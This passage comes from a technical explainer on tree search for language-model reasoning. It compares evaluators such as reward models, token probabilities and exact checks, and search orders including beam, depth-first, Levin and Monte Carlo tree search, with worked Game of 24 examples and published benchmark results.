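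The panel probably did better partly because its members were better at solving the problems. When Liu used the panel's most common answer directly, it was right on 70% of the same exam, more than any way of choosing among the 12 answers could achieve. The experiment also covers only finished answers. To use agreement on an unfinished solution, each panel member would have to complete it. Still, the result is a good reason to try a different model as the evaluator.

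Self-evaluation can work when the model reasons at length before giving a verdict, as Qwen3-14B did in the comparison by Xu and colleagues described earlier.

### The model's own probability

The generator already computes a probability for every token it writes, so a program can score a thought by multiplying these probabilities, without calling the model again. This assumes that thoughts the model is likely to write are likely to lead to a solution. The product favours short thoughts, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one. Averaging the log-probabilities per token reduces this bias. The score doesn't suit candidates that the model writes as a list, because the probability of the third item depends on the two before it.

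Pendurkar and Sharon tested this score with four small open models and counted evaluator calls as part of the budget. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B solved 70% when its probabilities guided the search and 49% with a depth-first search that also asked the model whether each step was valid. On four-step Blocksworld problems, it solved 29% and 19%. The two programs also explored the tree in different orders, so the score alone may not explain the gap. Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the generator's probability into the evaluator's score, but dropped the idea after mixed results.

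When the generator is strong, its average log-probabilities can score steps as well as a trained reward model. Huang and colleagues ran the same searches with each score. Llama 3.1 8B was one to two points more accurate with the reward model on all three maths sets. Qwen3-32B gained nothing from the reward model in beam search and did worse with it in Monte Carlo tree search, scoring 84% instead of 88% on the 500 competition problems and 16% instead of 27% on the 2024 AIME. Perhaps a reward model helps little when the generator is better at the problems than the reward model is.

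### Process reward models

A process reward model learns from solutions in which each step has a label. People can label the steps, but that is expensive. Alternatively, a model can complete the solution several times from each step, and the step's label is based on how often the completions succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, found these labels noisy, since a model may reach the right answer after a wrong step or the wrong answer after a right one.

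Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels and measured the effect with *ProcessBench* (2024). In this test, a model reads a worked solution and has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without, so a judge that approves everything or rejects everything scores badly.

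| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Success of completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. A reward model that is slightly better at picking finished answers may be much worse at finding the step that went wrong, which is what a tree search needs. None of the three beat taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. The completions and the language model agreed about where the error was in about 40% of the data. A model trained on only those examples was about as good at finding errors as one trained on all the judge's labels.

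Step judging has improved since then. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists trained reward models with 4 to 14 billion parameters that score between 74 and 76 on ProcessBench. It also lists ordinary models prompted to act as judges, of which GPT-4o scored 62 and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 88. This again suggests that reasoning before the verdict helps a lot, though it uses many more tokens. On the hardest problems, the best trained model in the paper still missed or misplaced the first error in 27.5% of the flawed solutions and reported an error in 21.7% of the flawless ones.

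Those tests are easier than scoring steps in a live search, because the judge has the whole solution. Without the later steps, a reward model in the same study located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases. It put the error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases, often because it marked an exploratory step as wrong when later reasoning justified it. With the later steps, it misplaced the error in 15.7% of cases. A search scoring a new candidate doesn't have later steps unless it uses extra compute to generate them.

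Reward models are also less reliable outside the field they were trained in. Liu found that the panel of models matched the best of four trained verifiers on mathematics and beat all of them on graduate-level science questions. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested their model on transcripts of AI agents doing household chores, shopping online and researching questions. It identified the earliest wrong step in 54% of transcripts, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt.

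### Rollouts and exact checks

Rollouts work best with an exact check of the final answer, because otherwise a fallible evaluator has to judge the result. Even with an exact check, the score depends on how well the model completes the solution. If a good state leads to a right answer in 20% of completions, eight rollouts from it will all fail 17% of the time. If a bad state leads to the right answer by luck in 5% of completions, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed 34% of the time.

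Rollouts also take a lot of computation. In a ten-step solution, running eight rollouts from each of five candidate first steps requires generating 360 further steps before the search chooses one. Chen and colleagues found their tree search 10 to 20 times slower than simpler methods, mostly because of rollouts. They tried scoring unfinished programs directly to save time, but the language models judged them poorly.

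An exact check is always right about what it tests, but it may test something narrow. For example, a database query can run without error and still return the wrong rows. A broader check, of whether an unfinished solution can still succeed, may amount to solving the problem. With three numbers left in the Game of 24, this check would have to try up to 108 sequences of equations, and would find the answer if there was one.

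Even a narrow check, such as whether a query runs, can make an evaluator much more accurate. Chen and colleagues looked at 50 cases in which CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code, had scored a wrong database query above a right one. In 25 of them, the wrong query didn't run. They then ran each query first, rejected the ones that failed and showed the evaluator the results of the rest. On their harder set of database questions, this raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy at telling right queries from wrong ones from 49% to 80%, and GPT-3.5's from 64% to 89%. On maths programs, CodeLlama-13B improved only from 62% to 71%, probably because a program with faulty reasoning usually still runs. Some queries took more than ten minutes on large databases, so they fetched only the first five rows and stopped each query after 60 seconds. The check still saved time overall because it removed bad branches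 early.

An exact check of the final answer, when one exists, can matter more than any advice the model gets. On 100 Game of 24 puzzles, Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 5% with one attempt and 3% when it checked and criticised its own answers over up to 15 rounds. When it sampled answers until an exact checker accepted one, it solved 28% with up to 15 samples and 42% with up to 25. When it was told what was wrong after each failed attempt, it solved 38% within 15 rounds. On graph colouring, such feedback did no better than sampling again without it.

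### Why these scores carry no guarantee

Classical search programs for routes and puzzles use a heuristic, a function that estimates the remaining cost of getting from a state to the goal. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates that cost. For a road trip, straight-line distance is admissible because no road is shorter. The A* algorithm always extends the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that A* with an admissible heuristic is certain to find the lowest-cost solution if one exists. The estimated total for a state on the lowest-cost path never exceeds that path's actual cost, so A* follows the path to the end before accepting a costlier solution.

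Scores from language models don't have this property. They usually estimate the chance of success, while a heuristic estimates remaining cost. A program can turn a probability s into a cost, such as −log s, but nothing prevents that cost from being too high. Calling a solvable state "impossible" amounts to giving it an infinite remaining cost, which is the largest possible overestimate. The A* guarantee also assumes that the program generates every possible next step, or at least the one it needs, whereas a language model proposes only a few.

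An admissible heuristic isn't necessarily useful. With n numbers left in the Game of 24, at least n − 1 equations remain, so n − 1 is an admissible estimate, but it gives every state on the same level the same value. It can't distinguish the solvable 4, 4, 10 from the unsolvable 10, 13, 13. None of the tree searches that Sharon surveyed calculated a heuristic from the rules of the task. Sharon suggests combining such a heuristic with the model's score where the task allows it, which could recover part of the guarantee. For other tasks, the practical protection against scoring errors is to keep several states or be able to return to discarded ones.

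### Whether the generator or the evaluator matters more

In the Game of 24 swap experiment described earlier, the quality of the generator mattered more than that of the evaluator. Using the weaker GPT-3.5 as the generator cut ToT's success rate from 74% to 31%, while using it as the evaluator cut the rate only to 64%. GPT-3.5 also needed three worked examples in its proposal prompt, instead of one, to work at all.

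Chen and colleagues came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They kept one generator, CodeLlama-13B, and varied the evaluator, comparing tree search with re-ranking, which is best-of-N with five samples. The tasks were turning questions into database queries, using the Spider and Bird datasets, and solving GSM8K problems by writing Python programs. In one experiment, they simulated evaluators of different quality by looking up the true result and inverting the score a set fraction of the time. Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator got better. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was 80% accurate or less, but it improved sharply at 90% and began to outperform re-ranking.

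They also tried real evaluators. On Spider and Bird, the generator's single most probable answer was right 62.3% and 16.0% of the time.

| Evaluator | Spider, re-ranking | Spider, tree search | Bird, re-ranking | Bird, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 56.2% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Trained CodeLlama-13B with query results | 70.3% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Perfect | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

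With the trained evaluator, tree search took 266 seconds per Bird question and re-ranking took 16. On the maths problems, tree search scored a few points higher than re-ranking, but the differences weren't statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo judged maths programs more accurately, picking the right one in 94% of pairs, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full searches because of its cost.

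Arithmetic shows why tree search needs such an accurate evaluator. Suppose one of five candidates is right, and the evaluator prefers it to any given wrong candidate 90% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, the evaluator would rank the right candidate first 66% of the time. If it preferred the right candidate only 75% of the time, that figure would fall to 32%. The real figures would be higher, because the comparisons share the right candidate's score, but the drop is steep and affects every level of the search.

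The two findings mostly don't conflict. On the Game of 24, a single chain succeeded 4% of the time, so the hard part was finding a workable step. On Spider, a single answer was right 62% of the time, so five samples often included a right one and the main task was to pick it. The generator also mattered in Chen and colleagues' results, since their tree search answered fewer than a third of the Bird questions even with a perfect evaluator.

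The searches also differed in how well they tolerated the evaluator's mistakes. ToT kept five states per level, so its evaluator only had to place a workable state among the top five. Chen and colleagues' search always extended the highest-scoring program and stopped at the first complete one it selected, so one wrong high score could decide the outcome. When re-ranking got a question right and tree search got it wrong, the evaluator's preference for a wrong program was the cause in between half and two-thirds of cases.

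With GPT-3.5 as its evaluator, ToT solved 64% of the Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 49% for the best of 100 chains. On Chen and colleagues' tasks, GPT-3.5 without execution results preferred the right program in only 64% to 72% of pairs. If its judgments on the Game of 24 were that weak, tree search doesn't always need 90% accuracy from its evaluator. Yao and colleagues don't report how accurate those judgments were, so the 90% figure is best treated as a finding about searches that commit early and generators that are often right already.

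The small test on partial solutions recommended earlier can also show whether the generator or the evaluator is the weaker part of a new search. It involves generating candidates from 50 partial solutions known to be solvable and having a person or a program mark the right ones. If many of the 50 have no right candidate, the generator, its prompt or the size of the thoughts should be changed. If there are right candidates but the evaluator ranks them below wrong ones, the options are to add an execution check, let the evaluator reason before its verdict, or try a different model. With 50 cases, each measured rate can be off by as much as 14 percentage points, so only large differences should determine which part to change.

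## Searching breadth-first, depth-first or best-first

Search order matters because the budget usually runs out before the program has explored the whole tree. *TSLM* (2026) compares depth-first and breadth-first search on trees that a language model writes itself, including the branches. Depth-first search was right more often on its first answer. Breadth-first search did slightly better when the test allowed three to six answers, and the two were equally accurate once they had covered the whole tree. The orders also differ in which states they delete, and deleting a state can eliminate the only solution.

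### Breadth-first search

The breadth-first version of ToT takes a width b and a number of levels T, and works as follows:

1. Start with a list that holds only the problem.
2. Generate candidate thoughts for every state on the list.
3. Score all the new states.
4. Keep the b states with the best scores and delete the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree has T levels, then write the answer from the best state left.

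For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues used a beam search that kept the best b = 5 states at each of T = 3 steps. Text generation programs have long used beam search on single tokens, with the model's probabilities as scores. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes newer versions that replace or supplement those probabilities with learned scores.

The search can't recover a deleted state. In the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13, suppose the evaluator rates (4, 4, 10) and (6, 9, 13) as "maybe" and five hopeless states as "sure". The program keeps those five, so after the first level it can no longer solve the puzzle, however much budget remains. The only protection is a larger b, which requires more computation at every level.

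Breadth-first search makes it fair to compare states, because all the states on a level contain the same number of thoughts. The evaluator never has to judge a promising start against a nearly finished solution. The program can also expand a whole level in parallel. But it uses almost as much computation on an easy problem as on a hard one, because it always builds every level before it answers.

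### Depth-first search

A depth-first search generates the candidates for one state, sorts them by score, and moves to the best one if its score is above a threshold. It repeats this from the new state until it reaches a finished solution or a state where no candidate passes. Then it goes back to the parent state and tries the next candidate there. It never generates the subtree under a state that scores below the threshold. The search needs to store only the current path and the untried candidates beside it.

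Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for their hardest task, five-by-five crosswords with five clues across and five down. They collected 156 puzzles from a website and tested on 20, spaced five apart because neighbouring puzzles had similar clues. The tree had at most ten levels, one for each word. At every state, the program turned the letters already on the board into constraints on the remaining clues. It then ran the proposal prompt five times, asking GPT-4 for words and its confidence in each, and combined the answers into one ranked list.

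GPT-4 evaluated each remaining clue separately, and the program abandoned the state if GPT-4 rated any clue impossible to fill. For example, if the first row is "tasks" and the second is "motor", the first column must start with "tm". No word for "to heap" starts that way, so the search can backtrack after two words. The program stopped after 100 steps and returned the deepest board it had reached, or the earliest if several were equally deep.

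| Method | Letters right | Words right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| ToT, depth-first | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| ToT, returning the best board visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| ToT without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| ToT without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The first two rows average ten samples per puzzle. With only 20 puzzles, each one accounts for five percentage points in the last column, so the word scores are a better guide to what each part of the search contributed.

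The search reached a fully correct board in seven puzzles but returned it in only four. It missed the other three because it returned the deepest board it found, and a wrong board could be just as deep and come earlier. The program had no reliable way to recognise a correct board, since simple code can check that every clue has a word of the right length but not that the word fits the clue.

Pruning helped overall, even though GPT-4 tended to reject rare words such as "agend". The rule is fragile because one false alarm discards a board. If GPT-4 wrongly rejected 5% of fillable clues, independently of one another, a correct board with five clues still open would survive only 77% of the time. False alarms are likely in small crosswords because words that interlock this tightly are often obscure. A softer rule, such as pruning only when two clues look impossible or when several samples agree,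 might keep more correct boards.

The row without backtracking understates how well a single path can perform. That version could overwrite letters, which the full search could not, and it ran for at most 20 steps instead of 100. Part of the drop from 60% to 20% of words correct must come from the lower step limit.

If the first choice in a depth-first search is wrong and nothing below it looks impossible, the program explores everything under that choice before it tries the second. The crosswords partly hide this weakness, which Pendurkar and Sharon call the initial-commitment problem. It's worse when the program stops at the first finished solution, because a wrong branch can usually produce one. Herr and colleagues dropped depth-first search from their comparison on Countdown and Sudoku after weak preliminary results.

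Depth-first search has a practical advantage on the hardware because a model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, and a search that keeps extending one path can reuse them directly. According to Sharon, a search that jumps between branches may have to recompute them, although newer serving software is narrowing the gap by sharing stored results among branches that begin with the same text.

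### Best-first search

A best-first search keeps one list, called the frontier, of all the states it has generated but not yet expanded. At each step it expands the state with the best score, wherever that state is in the tree, and adds the new states to the list. Unless the program also prunes, a low-scoring state stays on the list and can still be expanded if the higher-scoring ones fail.

The difficulty is that the scores must now be comparable across the whole tree. A first equation that leaves 4, 4, 10 is compared with a branch one step from the end, and a rating of "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" may not mean the same thing for both. Herr and colleagues also warn that the search can use up its budget on a branch that scored well early and overlook better ones. The search by Chen and colleagues made this kind of error.

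### Levin tree search

Levin tree search is a best-first search that ranks states without calling an evaluator. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, developed it for puzzles with a single player, and Pendurkar and Sharon applied it to thoughts. The cost of a state s is

cost(s) = d(s) / π(s)

where d(s) is the depth of the state and π(s) is the probability the model assigns to the path, found by multiplying the probabilities of its thoughts. The program always expands the state with the lowest cost.

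This example uses 4, 9, 10 and 13 again, with invented probabilities. The generator proposes 4 + 9 = 13, which cannot lead to 24, with probability 0.5, and 13 − 9 = 4, which can, with probability 0.3. After the first equation, no next step gets a probability above 0.2. After the second, the model gives 10 − 4 = 6 a probability of 0.6 and then 4 × 6 = 24 a probability of 0.9.

| Path so far | Depth | Path probability | Cost |
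|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 11.1 |
| 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24 | 3 | 0.162 | 18.5 |
| 4 + 9 = 13, then its likeliest next step | 2 | 0.1 | 20.0 |

The program goes down the table in order. It tries the wrong equation first but leaves that branch after one expansion, because everything below it costs at least 20. A depth-first search guided by the same probabilities would have worked through the wrong branch before trying another.

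Orseau and colleagues prove that a search that always expands the most likely path can run forever. In their example, one branch of a tree has probability 1/2 and then continues in an endless chain of certain steps. Every state in the chain keeps the probability 1/2, so the search never reaches a solution with probability 1/4 on the other side. A language model stuck repeating the same sentence produces a similar chain. Levin tree search eventually leaves such a chain because its cost also grows with depth.

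The formula also limits how long the search can take. If c is the lowest value it gives any solution, the program expands at most c states, not counting the root. Every state the program expands before reaching that solution has a value of at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. All the expanded states lie on paths to the tips of the explored tree, and the path to a tip at depth d has d states, again not counting the root. The number of expanded states is therefore at most the sum of the tips' depths, which is at most c times the sum of their probabilities. Those probabilities add up to at most 1 because the tips are alternatives to one another. In the example, c is 18.5 and the search needed four expansions.

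This limit is more useful when the model gives correct steps a high probability. For a ten-step solution, the limit is about 29 expansions if each correct step has a probability of 0.9, about 10,000 at 0.5, and 1.7 million at 0.3. Free prose raises the limit because a sentence of 20 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of only 12%, even if the model expresses the same idea in other words the rest of the time. Levin tree search therefore suits short thoughts in a standard form, such as moves in Blocksworld.

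When many different paths lead to a solution, Orseau and colleagues recommend sampling whole paths instead. Suppose a problem has 1,000 correct ten-step solutions, each with a probability of one in 10,000. Levin tree search is guaranteed to find one within 100,000 expansions. Independent samples each succeed one time in ten, so sampling takes about 100 steps on average. Mathematical prose probably resembles this case, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways. This may help explain why best-of-N is so hard to beat there.

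With language models, the guarantee becomes weaker still. Pendurkar and Sharon sampled up to three thoughts per state and removed duplicates. They show that the limit then applies only to the sampled tree, which may contain no correct solution if the sample misses the correct step. The limit also covers only how soon the search finds its first finished solution, which may be wrong.

### Levin tree search under a fixed budget

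Pendurkar and Sharon measured the budget in generated thoughts, counting a thought twice when the search also called the model to evaluate it. They set the budget for each task and model so that depth-first search always reached a finished solution, and they stopped every search once it found one. Levin tree search led in 21 of the 28 combinations of task and model and tied in the other seven. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Blocksworld puzzles, which they grouped by the number of steps needed.

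| Steps needed | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| 6 | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 12 | 6.5% | 0.0% |

Both searches do badly on the longer puzzles, so a better search order does not make up for a weak generator. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B solved no ten-step puzzle with either method.

When the task was to sort five numbers by swapping pairs, depth-first search used only the model's own probabilities and made no evaluator calls, so the comparison shows the effect of the search order alone. Levin tree search led by 3, 5, 0 and 4 percentage points across the four models, on 100 lists. On the PrOntoQA logic puzzles, where depth-first search also called an evaluator, the lead ranged from 3 to 21 points. The search order seems to help a little, and much of the remaining lead may come from avoiding evaluator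 calls.

Depth-first search had a slight lead on four-step puzzles at one intermediate budget, probably because it finishes a path sooner. Beam search with a width of three did about as well as Levin tree search on two-step puzzles but did worse on harder ones, because expanding three states at every level used up the budget.

The designer can also move Levin tree search towards either of the other orders by changing the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities in the cost formula. At a very low temperature, the likeliest path has a very low cost and the search behaves like a depth-first one. At a high temperature, the possible steps have similar probabilities and the search goes level by level. Pendurkar and Sharon tested this with the 3B model on four-step Blocksworld puzzles. After five seconds, the lowest temperature was best, with 4.5% of puzzles solved against 3.5%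 to 3.8% for the middle settings. After 20 seconds, the lowest had levelled off at about 8.5%, the middle settings had reached 10.5% to 12%, and the highest had solved about 2%.

### Searches modelled on A*

A*, introduced earlier, is a best-first search that adds the cost so far, g, to an estimate of the remaining cost, h. Two well-known methods apply this sum to reasoning steps.

*ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searches for sequences of calls to software tools, for instance to book a trip. A step gets a low g if the plan so far resembles a stored plan that worked, and if the model proposes the step often when sampled repeatedly. For h, the model writes out the rest of the plan, and the program combines the share of the whole plan already done with the position the same action usually has in stored plans.

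| Method | Tool tasks, GPT-3.5 | Tool tasks, GPT-4 | School maths, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 59.2% | 70.0% | 86.6% |
| ToT, depth-first | 59.5% | 69.9% | 89.2% |
| ToT, breadth-first | 59.9% | 69.3% | 91.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 64.8% | 72.1% | 91.0% |
| ToolChain* | 68.5% | 74.7% | 93.5% |

On the tool tasks, breadth-first and depth-first ToT scored less than a point apart, and neither did noticeably better than the plain model. Unlike them, ToolChain* could draw on a store of successful plans, which started from worked examples and grew during the test. Removing either part of its cost function lowered its success rate. With GPT-3.5, success fell from 68.5% to 62.3% without h, when the search behaved much like a breadth-first one, and to 40.3% without g, when it favoured whichever plan looked shortest.

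Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to estimate the chance that a solution can still end correctly after a given step. They labelled each step by completing the solution from it many times and recording whether the best completion was right. Their search, Q*, adds this estimate to a score for the steps so far and expands the state with the highest total, trying six candidates each time. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned for maths, it solved 78.8% of the GSM8K problems using the trained estimate alone, and 80.8% when a process reward model scored the earlier steps. Best-of-N with the same trained estimate solved 74.5%. On harder competition problems, Q* led best-of-N by 2.3 points with one model and 1.1 with another, and on short Python programs it led by 2 points. The search probably generated far more text than best-of-N, so these small leads may not hold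 if both methods use the same amount of computation.

Neither method has an admissible h, so neither keeps A*'s guarantee of finding the lowest-cost solution. In ToolChain*, a step that matches a stored plan exactly has zero cost, so the true remaining cost can be zero while the estimate is above zero. Q* maximises a score, so its estimate must never be too low, but a trained model makes errors in both directions. For the competition problems, Wang and colleagues also set the score for earlier steps to zero, to avoid using a reward model that might have seen the test problems, which leaves a plain best-first search on the trained estimate.

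Even if ToolChain* regained A*'s guarantee of finding the lowest-cost plan, that plan could still be wrong, because the lowest-cost plan is the one that most resembles past plans and what the model tends to generate. A* is most useful when the cost is something the user wants to minimise, such as the number of moves or the price of the tool calls.

### Which order suits which task

Sharon classified twelve implementations by task and search method and found that programs for tasks with short solutions, such as the Game of 24, keep several alternatives and rank them before going deeper. Programs for tasks with longer solutions follow one path to its end before comparing it with others. Those for crosswords use depth-first search, while those for Blocksworld and programming use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays paths out to an answer and feeds the result back up the tree.

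This is plausibly because a model can often predict whether a solution will work after one equation out of three, but usually not after one step out of ten. On longer problems, the program can judge a finished attempt more reliably. Cinquin and colleagues found that a reward model was less reliable early in a solution, which is consistent with this explanation.

Still, the pattern only describes what designers chose. Sharon doesn't claim that task length caused the choice or that the chosen order was best. Several entries don't fit the pattern neatly. Maths problems appear with both beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. The system that writes database queries token by token uses beam search despite its very deep trees, perhaps because grammar rules remove so many bad tokens. Sharon also lists Levin tree search on the Game of 24, although Pendurkar and Sharon's experiments left that puzzle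 out. The method appears on both sides because it can imitate either order, depending on its temperature.

For a new task, beam search is a sensible first choice if the tree has about three levels and the evaluator can rank unfinished solutions. Depth-first search with backtracking and a firm step limit is better if the tree is deeper and dead ends are easy to recognise, as when a word can't fit the board. If evaluation takes a lot of compute and the thoughts are short, Levin tree search needs no evaluator calls. An A*-style search is worth the extra work if each step uses real resources, such as time or money, or if there are enough solved examples to train an estimate.

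If users are waiting for an answer, beam search may still be preferable on a longer task, because it can run each level in parallel. If early scores are close to random and dead ends can't be detected until the last step, none of these search orders will select branches well, and sampling complete answers or using Monte Carlo tree search makes more sense. If the tree is small and code can check the answers, the program can generate and check every solution instead of choosing which branches to explore. Three levels with three candidates per state give only 27 finished solutions.

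## Running Monte Carlo tree search

A best-first search scores each state once, so one wrong high score can send it down a bad branch. Monte Carlo tree search updates a state's value each time it explores below that state, so the value of a promising first step falls if the steps after it lead to poor results. Rémi Coulom introduced the method in 2006 for programs that play Go, and it later became a core part of AlphaGo. The version for language models has no opponent, as Wei and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey. It looks for the best sequence of steps and uses a score for the answer in place of a win or loss.

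### The loop

The program repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

1. Selection: start at the root and move to the child that a selection rule prefers. Repeat from there until the path reaches a state that has no children yet.
2. Expansion: have the generator propose next thoughts from that state and add them to the tree.
3. Evaluation: estimate how good the new state is. The classic method is a rollout to a finished answer, but a prompt or a trained model can also supply the estimate.
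4. Backpropagation: go back up the path to the root, add one visit to every state on it, and include the new estimate in each state's value.

Because of the last step, a dead end at the third level also lowers the value of the first equation that led there. The value is usually the mean of all the estimates so far. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues recommend the mean for mathematics, where single estimates are noisy, and the maximum for programming, where tests can confirm a solution. If one completion passes the tests, the branch contains a solution, even if other completions from the same state fail.

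When the budget runs out, the program has to pick an answer. It can walk down from the root, taking the child with the highest value each time. It can also return the path to the leaf with the most visits, or the path that earned the highest reward in any single iteration. Hao and colleagues found that the path with the highest reward often worked best.

### Choosing a branch with UCT

The selection rule has to divide the budget between branches that have done well and branches the search has barely tried. The most common rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It picks the child with the highest value of

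Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the child's mean value, n is the number of times the search has visited the child, N is the number of times it has visited the parent, and c is a constant that the designer sets. The second term is a bonus for children with few visits. It shrinks as the search visits a child and grows slowly while the search visits the child's siblings, so no child drops out for good.

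This example uses the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 again, with c = 1 and a fallible evaluator that scores states from 0 to 1. The search has gone through the root ten times. The visit counts and mean scores are invented.

| First equation | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.52 | 1.92 |

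The program picks 4 + 9 = 13, even though it has the lowest mean, because one visit gives little evidence of its value. If the evaluation below it returns 0.1, the equation then has two visits and a mean of (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25, and the root has 11 visits.

| First equation | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
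| 4 + 9 = 13 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.34 |

Now the program picks 10 − 4 = 6. If that returns 0.5, the next visit goes to 4 + 9 = 13, by 1.36 to 1.29. That hopeless equation gets a third visit because at c = 1 the bonus still outweighs the difference in means after a dozen iterations. A game program that runs many thousands of simulations can tolerate these wasted visits, but a search that calls a language model at every step often can't. With c below about 0.22, the program would have picked 13 − 9 = 4 in the first table.

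The right c also depends on the scale of the scores. If the evaluator rated states from 0 to 10, the means in the first table would be 6, 5 and 4, and the program would pick 13 − 9 = 4 at c = 1 because the bonuses would hardly matter. A c copied from another system is meaningful only if both systems score on the same scale.

A child with no visits has an infinite bonus, so plain UCT tries every child once before it tries any child twice. If the generator proposes five thoughts and the search runs for ten iterations, half the iterations go to the first level.

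### Reasoning via Planning

RAP (Hao et al.) was one of the first systems to run this loop with a language model in every role. The same model proposes the actions and, with a second prompt, acts as the world model. A path through the tree therefore alternates between actions and explicit states, whereas a chain of thought for a planning problem usually lists only the actions.

| Task | State | Action | World model's job | Reward for a step |
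|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | arrangement of the blocks | pick up, put down, stack or unstack a block | predict what the move changes | probability of the action, plus progress towards the goal |
| GSM8K school maths | values worked out so far | a sub-question | answer the sub-question | usefulness of the sub-question, combined with confidence in the answer |
| PrOntoQA logic | the fact in focus | a rule from the list | apply the rule to get a new fact | the model's own verdict on the step |

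Progress in Blocksworld is the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. A state that meets all of them gets a very large reward, so that the program is sure to return that plan. To have the model evaluate its own step, the program prompts it with a question about the step's quality, and the reward is the probability that the next word is "Yes". Confidence in an answer is the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

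In a rollout, the program generates several actions at each state, takes the one with the highest reward, and continues until it reaches the end or a depth limit. It leaves out the parts of the reward that take the most computation, such as sampling an answer repeatedly. It also uses a similar quick score as the value of an action it has not yet visited, so it doesn't have to use the first iterations to try every child once. For maths and logic, the value of an action is the highest average reward per step that any continuation has reached. Averaging keeps a long solution from scoring higher just because it has more steps.

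Because the states are explicit, the program in Blocksworld can list the legal moves from the current arrangement, so the model can't choose an impossible one. The prompt can also leave out the earlier moves and present the current arrangement as a new, shorter problem. Hao and colleagues say that the model's action probabilities are a good guide when the goal is a few steps away but less reliable when it is far off.

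The RAP paper first tested the method on Blocksworld with LLaMA-33B, an open model with 33 billion parameters. It grouped 201 problems by the smallest number of actions needed to solve each one.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one chain | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of 10 chains correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one chain | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
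| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Across all the problems, RAP with 20 iterations solved 64% and GPT-4 solved 48%. RAP's lead comes from the shorter problems, as the two were nearly equal on six-step problems, at 42% and 40%. RAP was also given the list of legal moves and the count of goal conditions met, which GPT-4 was not. Still, ten chains from the same small model that RAP used almost never included a correct plan for four-step problems, so resampling could not have produced these results. Doubling the iterations barely changed RAP's results on the shorter problems but added 16 percentage points at six steps, where five moves per state give 15,625 possible sequences.

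A second test used Llama-2 70B with ten iterations on all 602 problems. In the easy setting, the worked examples in the prompt needed as many steps as the test problem, which requires knowing that number in advance. The hard setting used randomly chosen examples.

| Steps needed | One chain, hard | RAP, hard | RAP, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 14% | 76% | 99% |
| 6 | 2% | 74% | 75% |
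| 8 | 2% | 48% | 61% |
| 10 | 0% | 17% | 32% |
| 12 | 0% | 9% | 32% |

In the hard setting, RAP's success rate stays level up to six steps and then falls quickly. If every step were equally likely to succeed, a rate of 74% at six steps would imply about 55% at twelve, but the actual rate is 9%. One likely cause is the fixed budget of ten iterations, which can finish at most ten plans, however long they are.

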